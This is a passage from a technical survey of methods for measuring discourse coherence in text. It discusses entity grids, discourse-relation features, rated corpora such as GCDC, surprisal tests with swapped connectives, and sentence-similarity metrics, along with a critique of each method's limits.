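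On *Wall Street Journal* articles, the program picked the original 88.1 per cent of the time, against 85.7 per cent for the entity grid, which uses the grammatical roles of entities but not discourse relations. The program scored 86.5 per cent on news reports about earthquakes and 89.4 per cent on accident reports, against 83.6 and 89.9 per cent for the entity grid. Combining the two methods gave the best result on all three collections, at 89 to 92 per cent.

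It is less clear that the relations themselves were responsible. When Lin and colleagues deleted the class of each relation and kept only the argument number (first or second), accuracy rose slightly to 88.3 per cent on the *Journal* articles, but fell by 0.6 points on the earthquake reports and 2.3 on the accident reports. Accuracy was lower on every collection when they deleted the number and kept the class instead. Much of what the program learned was therefore whether a word appeared in the first or second argument of a relation, regardless of the relation's class. Because the first argument usually comes earlier in the text, this is partly information about word order.

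### Trees, and an objection to the matrix

PDTB relations rarely reach beyond neighbouring sentences, so Feng, Lin and Hirst (2014), in *The Impact of Deep Hierarchical Discourse Structures*, filled the matrix from RST trees instead. They replaced the argument numbers with nucleus and satellite. In the first sentence of one of their examples, the dollar falls after a turbulent day on Wall Street. In the next, worry about the stock market has been fading, and in the last, swings in share prices revive it and lead traders to sell dollars.

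The PDTB analysis links the first sentence only to the second, and only because they mention the same things. The RST tree links the first sentence to the rest of the passage with a background relation. The background role would be meaningless if every word in the passage had it, so the program follows the nuclei down each side of the tree and assigns the role only to words in the most central units. "Dollar" therefore has a background role in both the first sentence and the last.

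Feng and colleagues tested their program on shuffled texts and on essay scoring. On both tasks, full trees worked better than either PDTB relations or trees without their higher levels. This is encouraging because parsers are least reliable at the higher levels. Adding entity features improved the results on shuffled texts but made essay scoring worse.

Mohsen Mesgar and Michael Strube objected to both versions of the matrix in 2015. According to *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (Liu and Strube, 2025), they considered it a conceptual mistake to treat a relation as a property of an entity, since the purpose of a relation is to link sentences or EDUs. In "It rained all night. The match is off", the rain explains the cancellation, but the matrix stores a causal role for "rain" followed by an empty cell, and an empty cell followed by a causal role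 for "match", without linking the two. It also counts the same relation more often when the sentences contain more words.

The matrix can predict coherence despite the objection, as it evidently did on these tests. But it mixes relations with the repetition of words, which is a matter of cohesion, so it's hard to tell which of the two produced a good score.

### Texts with human ratings

Shuffled news articles are also unlike the incoherent writing that evaluators usually see. *Discourse Coherence in the Wild* (Lai and Tetreault, 2018) therefore introduced the Grammarly Corpus of Discourse Coherence (GCDC), a collection of ordinary writing from four sources: Yahoo Answers, Yelp reviews, emails from Hillary Clinton's office and emails from the energy company Enron. Each source supplies 1,000 texts for training and 200 for testing, all between 100 and 300 words long. Three trained annotators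 rated each text from 1 to 3 for how easy it was to understand, how well organised it was, and whether its details supported the main point.

The annotators often disagreed. Their weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement between low and high more than a disagreement of one step, ranged from 0.18 for Yelp to 0.39 for Yahoo. Each text's label depends on the average of its three ratings, with low up to 1.8, medium up to 2.2, and high above that. Because the ratings are whole numbers, only an average of exactly 2 counts as medium. Ratings of 2, 2 and 2 therefore give a medium label, as do ratings of 1, 2 and 3, while ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a low label. If a program can't predict these labels reliably, it may be partly because the labels are unreliable.

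Always choosing the most common coherence label would be right for 48.6 per cent of the test texts. The entity grid, which does very well on shuffled news, averaged only 43 per cent. ParSeq, the best of Lai and Tetreault's own models, averaged about 56 per cent, and it uses the text's words, sentences and paragraphs without any discourse labels.

CoheSentia is a dataset of short stories generated by GPT-3, which people rated for coherence from 1 to 5. Like Liu and Strube, Maimon and Tsarfaty use it alongside GCDC in *A Novel Computational Modeling Foundation for Automatic Coherence Assessment* (2023). Liu and Strube count 483 stories, with an average of seven sentences each. They merged the five ratings into low (1 and 2), medium (3 and 4) and high (5) because more than half of the stories have the top rating.

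### Scoring a tree from the bottom up

RST-Recursive, which Guz, Bateni and colleagues (2020), in *Neural RST-based Evaluation of Discourse Coherence*, tested on GCDC, avoids Mesgar and Strube's objection by attaching relations to stretches of text. It works in four steps:

1. A parser divides the text into EDUs and builds an RST tree.
2. A neural network reads the words of each EDU in order and turns them into a vector, a list of numbers representing the content.
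3. Another network works up the tree, merging two vectors into one at every join. It also receives a vector for the label on each side, such as "evidence, satellite".
4. At the top, the program puts the last two vectors side by side and calculates the probability that the text's coherence is low, medium or high.

In the bakery text, the first merger would combine the bank's refusal, labelled as the nucleus of an elaboration, with its satellite. The last merger would add the closure.

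The program outputs the most probable rating. For a finer score, an evaluator can average the ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, and their probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 3, or 2.3.

Guz and colleagues ran the program with different amounts of information. They left out the 1.5 to 2 per cent of texts that the parser couldn't handle.

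| Information available | Average accuracy on GCDC |
| --- | --- |
| None (always the commonest rating) | 48.1% |
| Shape of the tree | 48.1% |
| Shape and nuclearity | 49.2% |
| Shape, nuclearity and relations | 50.5% |
| All of these and the words | 53.0% |
| ParSeq alone | 55.1% |
| ParSeq with shape, nuclearity and relations | 55.4% |

The shape of the tree was useless by itself. When the program was given the labels as well, but none of the text's words, it did slightly better than guessing, so the labels contain some evidence of coherence. The full program did worse than ParSeq but needed 62 per cent fewer parameters.

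Adding the labelled tree to ParSeq raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, or two or three more texts classified correctly out of nearly 800. Guz and colleagues trained each version 1,000 times, and their narrow margins of error show that the gain wasn't due to a lucky training run, but not whether it would hold for other texts. They expected better parsers to increase the benefit, which was reasonable in 2020.

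### The airport example

Liu and Strube argue that a program needs to know about both entities and relations. Their example has four sentences, slightly reworded here:

1. Did you know John is still in Germany?
2. He meant to leave Berlin today but got caught in a citywide strike.
3. The roads were all blocked, and no buses or trains were running.
4. So he couldn't reach the airport and must spend a few more days in the city.

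The second and third sentences have no noun in common. A reader could connect the roads to the city, but a program that looks for repeated nouns and pronouns won't find a link. The discourse relation is easier to see because the third sentence gives details about the strike.

To represent both kinds of link, Liu and Strube turn the text into a graph. Two sentences have an entity link if they share a noun or refer to the same thing. A PDTB parser that can also answer "NoRel" supplies the relations between adjacent sentences. The program then writes each link as a triple, which consists of the earlier sentence, the type of link and the later sentence:

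| Triple | Basis for the link |
| --- | --- |
| (s1, entity, s2) | "He" is John |
| (s1, reason, s2) | The strike explains why John is still in Germany |
| (s1, entity, s4) | "He" is John |
| (s2, instantiation, s3) | The blocked roads and missing trains are instances of the disruption |
| (s2, entity, s4) | Both sentences are about John |
| (s3, result, s4) | The disruption keeps him from the airport |

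Now suppose the last sentence says Maria couldn't reach the airport. The result relation can still hold, because blocked roads would stop Maria too, and the other two relations are unaffected. A score based only on relation labels wouldn't change. But the reader expected to hear about John and has no idea who Maria is. In the graph, the entity link between the first and last sentences disappears. The link between the second and last remains only if the program recognises that "the city" is Berlin.

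The opposite fault is just as easy to construct. If the last sentence said "So he likes spinach", all the links through John would remain, but the result relation would make no sense. A parser might still label the sentence a result because of the "so". The graph represents the relations the parser assigns, which may not be valid.

### Giving the graph to a program

Liu and Strube tried two ways of using the graph. In the fusion method, a language model turns each sentence into a vector. The program puts these vectors in a sequence with vectors for the entity links and relations. Each item has a start and an end position. For example, the third sentence is at (3, 3), and the result relation is at (3, 4) because it joins the third sentence to the fourth.

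A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, then processes the row. It works by attention, which means that it updates each item with a weighted mixture of the others. To make it follow the graph, Liu and Strube add a mask to the attention scores:

weights = softmax(A + M)

A contains the ordinary scores, which depend on the items' content and positions. M is 0 where one item may use another and −∞ where it may not. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and a score of −∞ becomes a weight of 0. Any sentence can use any other sentence, but only the entity links and relations attached to it. The third sentence of the airport text can therefore use "instantiation" and "result" but not "reason". The program predicts a low, medium or high rating from the output.

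The prompting method is simpler. Liu and Strube gave the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 a prompt listing the sentences and the triples, and asked it to rate the text's coherence, taking both into account. They tested the model without fine-tuning (zero-shot) and after fine-tuning it on rated texts.

### What the relations add

For each method, Liu and Strube compared four versions of the program, which used the text alone, the text with entity links, the text with relations, or all three. The table gives the percentage of texts that each version rated correctly. The zero-shot GCDC figure for text alone is the average across the four sources, which differs slightly from the average printed in the paper.

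| Method and corpus | Text | With entities | With relations | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fusion with RoBERTa, GCDC | 60.10 | 61.83 | 62.48 | 63.24 |
| Fusion with Llama, GCDC | 59.27 | 60.73 | 61.51 | 63.18 |
| Zero-shot prompt, GCDC | 41.75 | 45.00 | 46.50 | 46.88 |
| Fine-tuned prompt, GCDC | 58.96 | 59.84 | 60.50 | 61.33 |
| Fusion with RoBERTa, CoheSentia | 60.64 | 63.13 | 63.74 | 66.24 |
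| Fusion with Llama, CoheSentia | 63.13 | 65.80 | 66.65 | 69.12 |
| Zero-shot prompt, CoheSentia | 50.10 | 51.35 | 52.17 | 53.83 |
| Fine-tuned prompt, CoheSentia | 64.95 | 65.38 | 66.42 | 67.28 |

Adding discourse relations improved the score in every row, always by more than adding entity links did. With RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, relations added 2.4 points on GCDC and 3.1 on CoheSentia. The consistency of the gains is better evidence than any single gain, since the 2.4 points on GCDC amount to only about 19 of its 800 test texts.

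How much discourse relations improve the score can also depend on whether the program already has the entity links. When the RoBERTa version for GCDC has them, relations add only 1.4 points, so the two kinds of link partly duplicate each other there. On CoheSentia, relations add 3.1 points with or without the entity links.

Strictly, the labels add no information to the text, because the parser derived them from the same words, but they do bring in knowledge that the parser gained from thousands of hand-labelled relations. This would explain why the gains from prompting on GCDC were smaller after fine-tuning. Entities and relations together added 5.1 points to the zero-shot score but only 2.4 to the fine-tuned score. Liu and Strube also suspect that the model learns some of these signals during fine-tuning without the labels.

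The labels were more useful for spotting bad texts than good ones. Liu and Strube also tested their programs on essays by learners of English, whose low, medium or high scores reflect overall quality. On one essay question, over 90 per cent of the essays had a medium or high score, and fusion with Llama correctly classified only 66.7 per cent of the low-scoring essays from the text alone. Adding relations raised this to 74.4 per cent, and adding both relations and entities raised it to 81.2 per cent. Accuracy on the high-scoring essays barely changed.

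Relations also improved accuracy on unfamiliar material. Liu and Strube trained the program on Enron emails and tested it on the other three GCDC sources. With fusion and Llama, accuracy was 47.5 per cent for text alone, 51.0 with relations and 53.8 with both kinds of link. With the fine-tuned prompt, the figures were 52.5, 54.8 and 56.0 per cent. Accuracy also rose when the program was trained on one essay question and tested on the others, from 68.8 to 74.4 per cent with fusion and from 76.7 to 78.6 with the prompt.

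The 6.3-point gain on the GCDC texts came from a very low starting point. The text-only fusion program was less accurate than a simple rule that always gives each source its most common rating, which would be right about 50 per cent of the time. Adding the links made the program slightly more accurate than that rule.

Individual cases also show that listing relations in a prompt does not guarantee that the model will use them sensibly. Liu and Strube print one case where the relations helped, an Enron email that annotators had rated low. The version with text alone and the version with entity links both rated it medium. With relations, Llama correctly rated it low, because most of the relations were mere conjunctions. But in a Yelp review that was also rated low, four of the first seven relation labels were "NoRel". Llama still rated the review medium, with the explanation that the relations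 gave it a clear narrative flow.

### How far to trust the ratings

The best average accuracy on GCDC in Liu and Strube's table is 63.2 per cent, so the program gives more than a third of the texts the wrong one of three ratings. It is too unreliable to judge a single text, but it could still reveal a large difference between two big collections, provided it makes similar mistakes on both.

Maimon and Tsarfaty report much higher accuracy. Before training the language model T5-large on the coherence ratings, they trained it on five related tasks: recognising discourse relations, ordering shuffled sentences, finding an irrelevant sentence, deciding whether one statement follows from or contradicts another, and identifying links between noun phrases. Accuracy on GCDC was 76.4 per cent with this preparation and 56.3 per cent without it. With translation and grammatical tasks instead, accuracy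 was 52.8 per cent, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

Their result doesn't show that relations alone add 20 points, because several combinations of tasks helped, and the researchers single out judging whether statements follow from or contradict each other as particularly useful. They also trained on all four GCDC sources together, whereas Liu and Strube trained on each separately, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. But the result suggests that a program can score above 63 per cent on this corpus, and that relation labels are only one of several kinds of information it needs. Given how often the annotators disagreed, it would be useful for another team to repeat the experiment.

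None of these experiments fully separates the effect of valid relations from the effect of simply having labels. A useful test would keep all the links in Liu and Strube's graphs but shuffle the relation names. If accuracy hardly fell, as when Lin and colleagues deleted the relation classes for the *Journal* articles, the program would be relying on something other than which relation holds. Researchers could also replace a valid cause with a false one and check whether the score drops.

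A program trained to sort texts into three broad levels would probably put most stories by current models in the same level. More than half of the GPT-3 stories already had the top rating, and newer stories are likely to have even fewer obvious faults.

### Variety as a measure of coherence

A score can also come from a formula, with no rated texts to learn from. Ilinykh, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs Vision-Language Models*, propose one for stories about a series of pictures. Their Narrative Coherence Score averages five measures. One is the variety of the implicit relations between neighbouring segments, where a segment is the text about one picture:

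D = U / T

T is the number of relations that a classifier labels in the story, and U is the number of distinct relation types. A story with five relations of two types has a D of 2/5, or 0.4. The other measures cover how much the story focuses on a few recurring entities, how often its topic changes, how steadily its characters reappear, and how well its mentions of characters match the pictures. The researchers put each measure through tanh, a function that compresses larger values. They then take an ordinary average, and also a geometric mean, which penalises a story that does badly on any one measure.

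They compared human stories for 60 picture sequences with stories by five models. The human stories averaged 2.40 types among 4.78 relations, and their variety averaged 0.46 after the tanh step. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.43 and GPT-4o 0.41, neither significantly below the human average. The three open models scored significantly lower than the human average, between 0.35 and 0.39. For the overall score, people averaged 0.50 and the models 0.32 to 0.46.

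In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026), who also worked on the original study, states the assumption behind the variety measure: a text with a wider range of implicit relations and more persistent characters will generally be more coherent. This is plausible for stories, because the reader never learns why anything happened if every event is linked to the last by "and then". In Hemmatian and colleagues' corpus, the human documents also had more causal relations and higher quality ratings than the generated ones. That finding is evidence that causal relations matter, but it doesn't show that variety in general does.

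The formula fails on some simple cases, such as Hobbs's two unrelated sentences about John's train journey and his liking for spinach. The classifier, DeDisCo, has no label for unrelated sentences, so it assigns the pair a relation. With one relation and therefore one type, D is 1/1, the highest possible value.

Longer texts raise a similar problem. A clear account of six events in order has five temporal relations, so its D is 1/5. A jumble of six segments could receive five different labels and a D of 1. After the tanh step, these values become 0.20 and 0.76. If the other four measures were equal, the jumble's overall score would be 0.11 higher, which is more than the gap between the scores of people and any model except Llama 4 Scout. A single classification error in the clear account would double its D.

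The Enron email that annotators rated low can serve as a rough test on real text. Liu and Strube list seven relations for it: four conjunctions, one cause and two cases of "NoRel". This gives a D of 3/7, or 0.40 after the tanh step, almost the same as GPT-4o's average. Leaving out the two "NoRel" labels only lowers the result to 0.38. The comparison isn't exact because the parser and labels differ from those in the picture study, but the variety of relations in this incoherent email isn't unusually low.

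The formula also depends on length. With DeDisCo's 17 labels, a text with 40 relations can't have a D above 17/40. This hardly affects the comparison by Ilinykh and colleagues, because all their stories had about the same number of segments, but it would matter in a comparison between a paragraph and an essay.

The researchers' follow-up gives another reason to doubt that the score measures coherence. They gave new writers and the same models longer instructions that explicitly asked for a coherent story. One would expect a measure of coherence to rise, but the overall human score fell from 0.50 to 0.48, and the variety of relations in the human stories fell from 0.45 to 0.41. However, the new stories were about twice as long and came from different people, so the instructions may not have caused the drops.

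Ilinykh and colleagues say the score is meant to show that people and models organise stories differently, not that people do better on every measure. Their results support that more modest claim. To justify calling the score a measure of coherence, they would need reader ratings, which the paper doesn't report. The 60 human stories and 300 generated ones from the main comparison would be enough for a first test. Readers could rate each story without knowing its source, and the researchers could check whether variety predicts the ratings among stories with the same number of relations.

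## Testing relations with a language model's own probabilities

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and these probabilities can be used to test discourse relations without a parser or rated texts. If a model has learned how people use "but" and "because", it should give a clause a higher probability after the connective that suits it.

The usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a word in its context:

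surprisal = −log<sub>2</sub> P(word | context)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. The surprisal of a clause is the sum of the surprisals of its words.

### Swapping the connective

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in only one respect. Here that is the connective:

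- Jazz is good, but my favorite is country music.
- Jazz is good, because my favorite is country music.

If "my favorite is country music" has a surprisal of 18 bits after "but" and 21 bits after "because", the 3-bit difference means the clause is 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 times as likely after "but".

The second clause is the right thing to score because a left-to-right model computes the connective's probability from the preceding words alone. After "Jazz is good", a high probability for "but" means only that people often qualify such praise. If the next clause isn't a contrast, the mismatch can only affect the probabilities of the words after "but".

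In *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021) saw a similar effect with 273 pairs like the one about the councilmen and the demonstrators, where the swapped phrase is a noun. GPT-2 gave the sensible version the lower surprisal in 53 per cent of pairs when the researchers scored the whole sentence, and in 59 per cent when they scored only the words after the swap.

### Frequency and length

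Including the connective in the score would favour common connectives. If "but" had a surprisal of 3 bits and "nevertheless" 12, the 9-bit gap could outweigh any difference in how well the second clause fits. Scoring only the second clause removes this bias but leaves another, because some clauses are more likely after "but" than after "because", regardless of the preceding text.

*Surface Form Competition* (2021) suggests a control for this. It divides the probability of an answer in context by its probability after a short neutral prompt, which can be just the end of the original prompt, such as "because". With surprisals, the division becomes a subtraction. These figures are invented:

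| Surprisal of "my favorite is country music" | After "but" | After "because" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With "Jazz is good" before the connective | 18 bits | 21 bits |
| With the connective alone | 20 bits | 22 bits |
| Reduction due to the first clause | 2 bits | 1 bit |

"But" still wins, though by a factor of two instead of eight. The rest of the original gap had nothing to do with jazz.

Length distorts the comparison when the second clauses differ. Each extra word adds to a clause's total surprisal, which penalises long clauses. Averaging over the words can have the opposite effect. A five-word clause with a total of 20 bits averages 4 bits a word, while a ten-word clause with a total of 30 bits averages 3, although the longer clause is about a thousand times less likely. In a swap test the second clause stays the same, so the total and the average always rank the connectives in the same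 order.

Holding the clause fixed also holds its position in the document fixed. *Expect the Unexpected?* (2026), a study of how the prominence of people and things in a text affects surprisal, found higher surprisal for mentions later in a document and used minimal pairs to control for this.

### Swapped connectives in parliamentary text

Beyer and colleagues ran the swap test on proceedings of the European Parliament. Annotators had already labelled the connectives in this corpus by sense, separating "since" meaning "because" from "since" meaning "from that time on". The researchers replaced each of seven connectives with the other six and compared the average surprisal of the text that followed. The score is the share of items in which the original connective gave the lower surprisal, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

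They tested the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained further on Reddit conversations. The table gives some of the GPT-2 results, with averages calculated from the paper's figures.

| Original connective | Replaced by "although" | Replaced by "since" | Replaced by "however" | Average of all six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "since" (time) | 96% | – | 96% | 96% |
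| "although" (concession) | – | 86% | 92% | 88% |
| "since" (cause) | 61% | – | 83% | 78% |
| "though" (concession) | 43% | 87% | 79% | 77% |
| "as" (cause) | 44% | 28% | 80% | 61% |

Beyer and colleagues conclude that causal senses were especially hard, and the table supports this, though less strongly than their text does. They report averages of 66 per cent for causal "since" and 52 per cent for causal "as", but the six scores in the table average 78 and 61 per cent. Dividing the totals by seven instead of six gives roughly the lower figures.

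Some of the low scores aren't errors either. "Though" and "although" mean the same thing, so we shouldn't expect the original to score higher. "Since" can replace a causal "as" without changing the relation, and is often clearer. The 44 per cent for replacing causal "as" with "although" is a real failure, because that swap changes the relation. But "as" has many other uses, as in "as a member of this committee", so a full clause may be less likely after it. The neutral-prompt control could have tested this.

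The researchers had no human judgements of the altered sentences. Aktaş and Roth (2025), in *Information-Theoretic and Prompt-Based Evaluation of Discourse Connective Edits in Instructional Text Revisions*, show why such judgements matter. They collected cases where wikiHow editors had replaced the connective at the start of a sentence, and three annotators compared the two versions in 100 of them. The versions were equally good in 36 cases, and in 45 both were acceptable but one was better. Only one version was acceptable in the other 19.

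In those 19 cases, the average surprisal from a larger GPT-2 was lower for the acceptable version in 15 and tied in four. In the 45 milder cases, it agreed with the annotators 26 times and disagreed 12 times. The sample is small, and the averages included the connective itself, so the connective's frequency may have affected the result. Still, surprisal seems better at catching clear errors than at judging matters of taste, which suits an evaluator looking for invalid relations.

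### Filling in the connective

BERT and similar models can use the second clause when predicting a connective. In *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives*, Pandia, Cong and Ettinger (2021) tested eight such models. They first hid the connectives in 17,476 PDTB passages and checked whether each model ranked the original above 65 alternatives. The models did so in 42 to 66 per cent of cases. The best one, RoBERTa-large, restored 79 per cent of the connectives that signalled a conjunction but only 34 per cent of those that signalled a result. When BERT and RoBERTa were wrong, they often chose "and".

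Ordinary text contains many clues to a connective besides the relation, so the researchers also adapted 30 pairs of passages from a psycholinguistic study by Drenhaus and colleagues. In one pair, Mr Brown plans to look for new glasses and shoes, and the glasses are more urgent. The two versions differ only in whether he then goes to the optician, which makes "therefore" the right connective, or to the shoe store, which makes it "however". A model passed only if it preferred a causal connective in the first version and a concessive one in the second.

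Guessing would pass about 25 per cent of the pairs. Seven of the eight models passed at most 10 per cent, and the largest ALBERT passed 30 per cent, or nine pairs. The seven did worse than guessing because they usually chose the same type of connective in both versions. The smallest ALBERT, for instance, chose concessive connectives almost everywhere, so it was right on 90 per cent of the concessive versions and 10 per cent of the causal ones, but on no complete pair.

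This is strong evidence against those models, none of which had more than 355 million parameters. It doesn't apply to current ones, which are far larger and trained on much more text. Scoring by pairs is still worth copying, because it exposes a fixed preference that an average over single items can hide.

### Reversing an expectation

In *Investigating the Effect of Discourse Connectives on Transformer Surprisal*, Cong, Chersoni and colleagues (2023) measured the surprisal of verbs such as "celebrated" for three models, using the "even so" stories from the brain-response experiment, including the one about the history exam. Without a connective, that story is incoherent if Liz failed the exam, but with "even so" or "however" it is incoherent if she aced it. The table shows how much higher the verb's surprisal is in the incoherent version, on a logarithmic scale.

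| Connective | DistilGPT-2 (82 million parameters) | GPT-2 (124 million) | GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.70 | 1.04 | 2.14 |
| "Even so" | −0.21 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| "However" | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

A positive figure in the last two rows means the connective reversed the model's prediction. After "even so", only GPT-Neo's figure differs reliably from zero, and it is a quarter of the figure without a connective. The gap in people's coherence ratings shrank by a similar proportion, from 3.1 points to 0.9.

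The last row shows a reliable reversal after "however" in all three models, larger than the one after "even so". Cong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the effect of the connective disappears with "however", because adding it made no overall difference to surprisal. "However" is probably far more common in the training data, which might explain why even the small models showed the reversal.

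In *On the influence of discourse connectives on the predictions of humans* (2024), a team that included the same four researchers repeated the test in Italian and Mandarin Chinese, with people as well as models. In one story, a blind woman has an operation, her doctor is optimistic or pessimistic about the results, and her sight improves. In both languages, people rated the pessimistic type of story as more plausible when "even so" or "however" introduced the surprising outcome.

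None of the models had a matching drop in surprisal. In the seven-billion-parameter Chinese version of Llama 2, the outcome verb's surprisal was 1.3 units higher in the implausible stories than in the plausible ones when there was no connective. Adding either connective narrowed the gap to about 0.5 units but didn't reverse it. The Italian models showed no reliable effect of plausibility even without a connective.

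The failure in Italian may reflect the method more than it reflects how connectives work. Language models split unfamiliar words into pieces, and 45 per cent of the Italian target verbs weren't in GPT-2's vocabulary as whole words. The surprisal of a split word was the sum of the surprisals of its pieces, and these totals tended to be unusually high. Model size is a less likely explanation, since Llama 2 did no better than GPT-2 in Italian.

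The human results were also mixed. People rated the stories with a suitable connective as more plausible, but generally read them more slowly than the implausible ones without a connective. The models' surprisals therefore conflict more clearly with the ratings than with the reading times. The choice of model can depend on which human measure an evaluator cares about. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports that larger models better match the words people use to fill in a blank, whereas earlier studies found that smaller models usually fit reading times better.

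### Learning about unfamiliar things from a connective

In all these tests, a model can rely on what it knows about exams or opticians. Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025), in *WUGNECTIVES*, removed most of that help by using invented words. If someone says "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", a listener can infer that wugs are leafy vegetables. "Even though I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" supports the same inference. The researchers asked models whether wugs are leafy vegetables and compared the probabilities each model gave to "yes" and "no", except for one model, which wrote out its reasoning before answering.

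The benchmark has 740 such statements in 12 wordings each, or 8,880 items, with 41 connectives. The 17 models tested were open and had between 500 million and 14 billion parameters. On causal connectives, 13 of the 17 scored at least five percentage points above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On concessive connectives, all 17 scored at chance. Accuracy was not reliably higher for larger models or for more frequent connectives. The reasoning model did better than the others of its size on every type of relation except concession.

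One possible reason is that models ignore the connective and answer "yes" after "love" and "no" after "hate". This shortcut gives the right answer in the causal examples but the wrong one in the concessive examples. Consistent with this, some models scored below 50 per cent when "although" or "even though" opened the sentence. Another shortcut could inflate scores on temporal connectives. When the connective puts the earlier event first, a model that always names the first event mentioned would be right 92.5 per cent of the time.

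Brubaker and colleagues also replaced the invented words with real ones, as in "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale". Scores rose, and larger models now did better, but concessions improved least. With real words, a model can answer correctly because it knows that mangos are fruits, without using the connective.

Models handled concession better in *For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026), where they chose between "able" and "unable" in sentences that differed only in "so" or "yet". "She breaks rules, so she was ___ to join the team" needs "unable", but replacing "so" with "yet" changes the answer to "able". Both answers flip if the sentence says she doesn't break rules, so a model can't succeed by always pairing "so" with "able". Without worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B had an F1 of 0.96 and Mistral 7B had 0.80.

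The researchers also copied the model's internal activity at "so" into its processing of the matching "yet" sentence. In the early and middle layers, this pushed the model towards the answer for the "so" sentence, which is direct evidence that it uses the connective. *Discursive Circuits* used a similar technique on GPT-2 medium, after training it to continue "Bob is hungry, so" with "he goes to the canteen" and "Bob is hungry, but" with "the canteen is closed". The trained model chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time.

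WUGNECTIVES included a close relative of the Llama model that did well on "so" and "yet", which suggests that the difference probably lies in the tasks. It is common knowledge that breaking rules can keep someone off a team, and "yet" only reverses that expectation. With wugs, the model has to work backwards from a denied expectation to a fact it has never seen. The "so" and "yet" task is closer to what a writer does when using "although" about familiar things.

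These 2026 experiments used open models from 2023 and 2024. Tests on the strongest current models are scarce, partly because developers often don't release their models' probabilities. For this reason, Aktaş and Roth measured surprisal with GPT-2 and could test GPT-4.1-mini only by prompting it. An evaluator can ask any chatbot which connective fits, but a model's stated judgements don't always match its probabilities.

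### Using the test on generated text

A swap test compares how likely a continuation is after each of two connectives, and the two probabilities nearly always differ. For example, after "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul", the continuation "he likes spinach" will be more likely with one of the connectives "but" and "because" than with the other, although neither makes sense without some special background. A large gap in surprisal therefore shows that one connective fits better than the other, but not that the relation is valid.

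Repeated words can also make an incoherent text look better. In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested ten models trained on Dutch, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one story, Megan eats a yellow pear but not a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. This is incoherent because she hadn't eaten one before. The models gave "apple" a higher surprisal here than in coherent versions, but a lower one than in a version that hadn't mentioned an apple. Readers' eye movements show the same illusion. Repetition affects a swap test less because both versions contain the same earlier words, but a generator would score better on raw surprisal by repeating itself.

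A good explanation can also have a low probability. "The match is off because a badger dug up the pitch" gives a good cause that few models would predict. Even a familiar cause scores low in unusual wording, because the model divides probability among different ways of saying the same thing. The neutral-prompt control corrects for rare words but not for an original idea, which may remain unlikely in its context however well it explains the cancellation.

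The most serious problem arises when a model scores its own writing. If the model samples a clause from its own probabilities after "so", that clause will, on average, have a lower surprisal after "so" than after "but". The average difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. GPT-2 wrote "My husband is a detective so he loves my family", and that sentence could easily pass a test scored by GPT-2. A different model should do the scoring, preferably one with different training data, since related models may share the same errors.

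Even a perfect score on test items wouldn't show that a model uses connectives validly when it writes, because the experimenter has already supplied the connective and made sure that one answer fits. A writer also has to decide when a causal claim is justified, which is where Ko and Li's fine-tuned GPT-2 was weakest. A model that fails test items about invented things such as "wugs" may still use "although" correctly in an essay about a familiar subject.

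The test is probably most useful for deciding which relations people should check first. An evaluator could try several replacements for each connective in the generated texts, each signalling a different relation from the original, score every version with a separate model, and send people the sentences in which a replacement scored higher than the original. Invalid relations should be more common in that group, so finding them would take fewer judgements. As with a parser's output, people should also check a sample of the other sentences, because the test will miss errors to which the scoring model also gives a high probability.

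## Limits of coherence metrics that do not identify relations

Many researchers measure coherence without using discourse relations. They calculate how similar neighbouring sentences are, train a classifier to recognise shuffled articles, or ask a chatbot for a rating. These methods are easy to run, but they respond to things that usually accompany coherence, so they can give a good score to a text whose sentences are on one subject but don't follow from each other.

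### Similarity between sentences

To compare two sentences, a program first turns each into a vector, arranged so that sentences with similar content have vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine of two vectors is a fraction. The top multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. For example, (4, 3) and (3, 4) both have length 5, and the top is 12 + 12 = 24, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Real sentence vectors have hundreds of numbers.

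Gupta, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) report this measure as "Discourse Coherence" in *Narrative-UFET*. They wanted short stories about particular people and things to test programs that classify such entities, and compared seven language models as possible authors. One of their two coherence scores compares each sentence with the one before it, and the other compares each sentence with a fixed sentence that the story had to include.

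The formula doesn't account for which relation holds. Suppose an evaluator splits the jazz sentence at its connective and makes one vector from "Jazz is good" and another from "my favorite is country music". The vectors are the same whether the connective was "but" or "because", so both versions get the same score. Gupta and colleagues make their vectors from whole sentences, connectives included, so changing the connective would change their scores slightly. But the scores could go up or down, because the formula doesn't measure whether the connective fits.

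The order of the sentences also matters little. Reversing a story leaves the average similarity between neighbours unchanged, because the pairs of neighbours are the same and cosine similarity is symmetric. The average similarity to the fixed sentence is the same in any order, so all of the roughly 3.6 million arrangements of a ten-sentence story get the same score on that measure. Repeating one sentence ten times would give the maximum score of 1 for similarity between neighbours.

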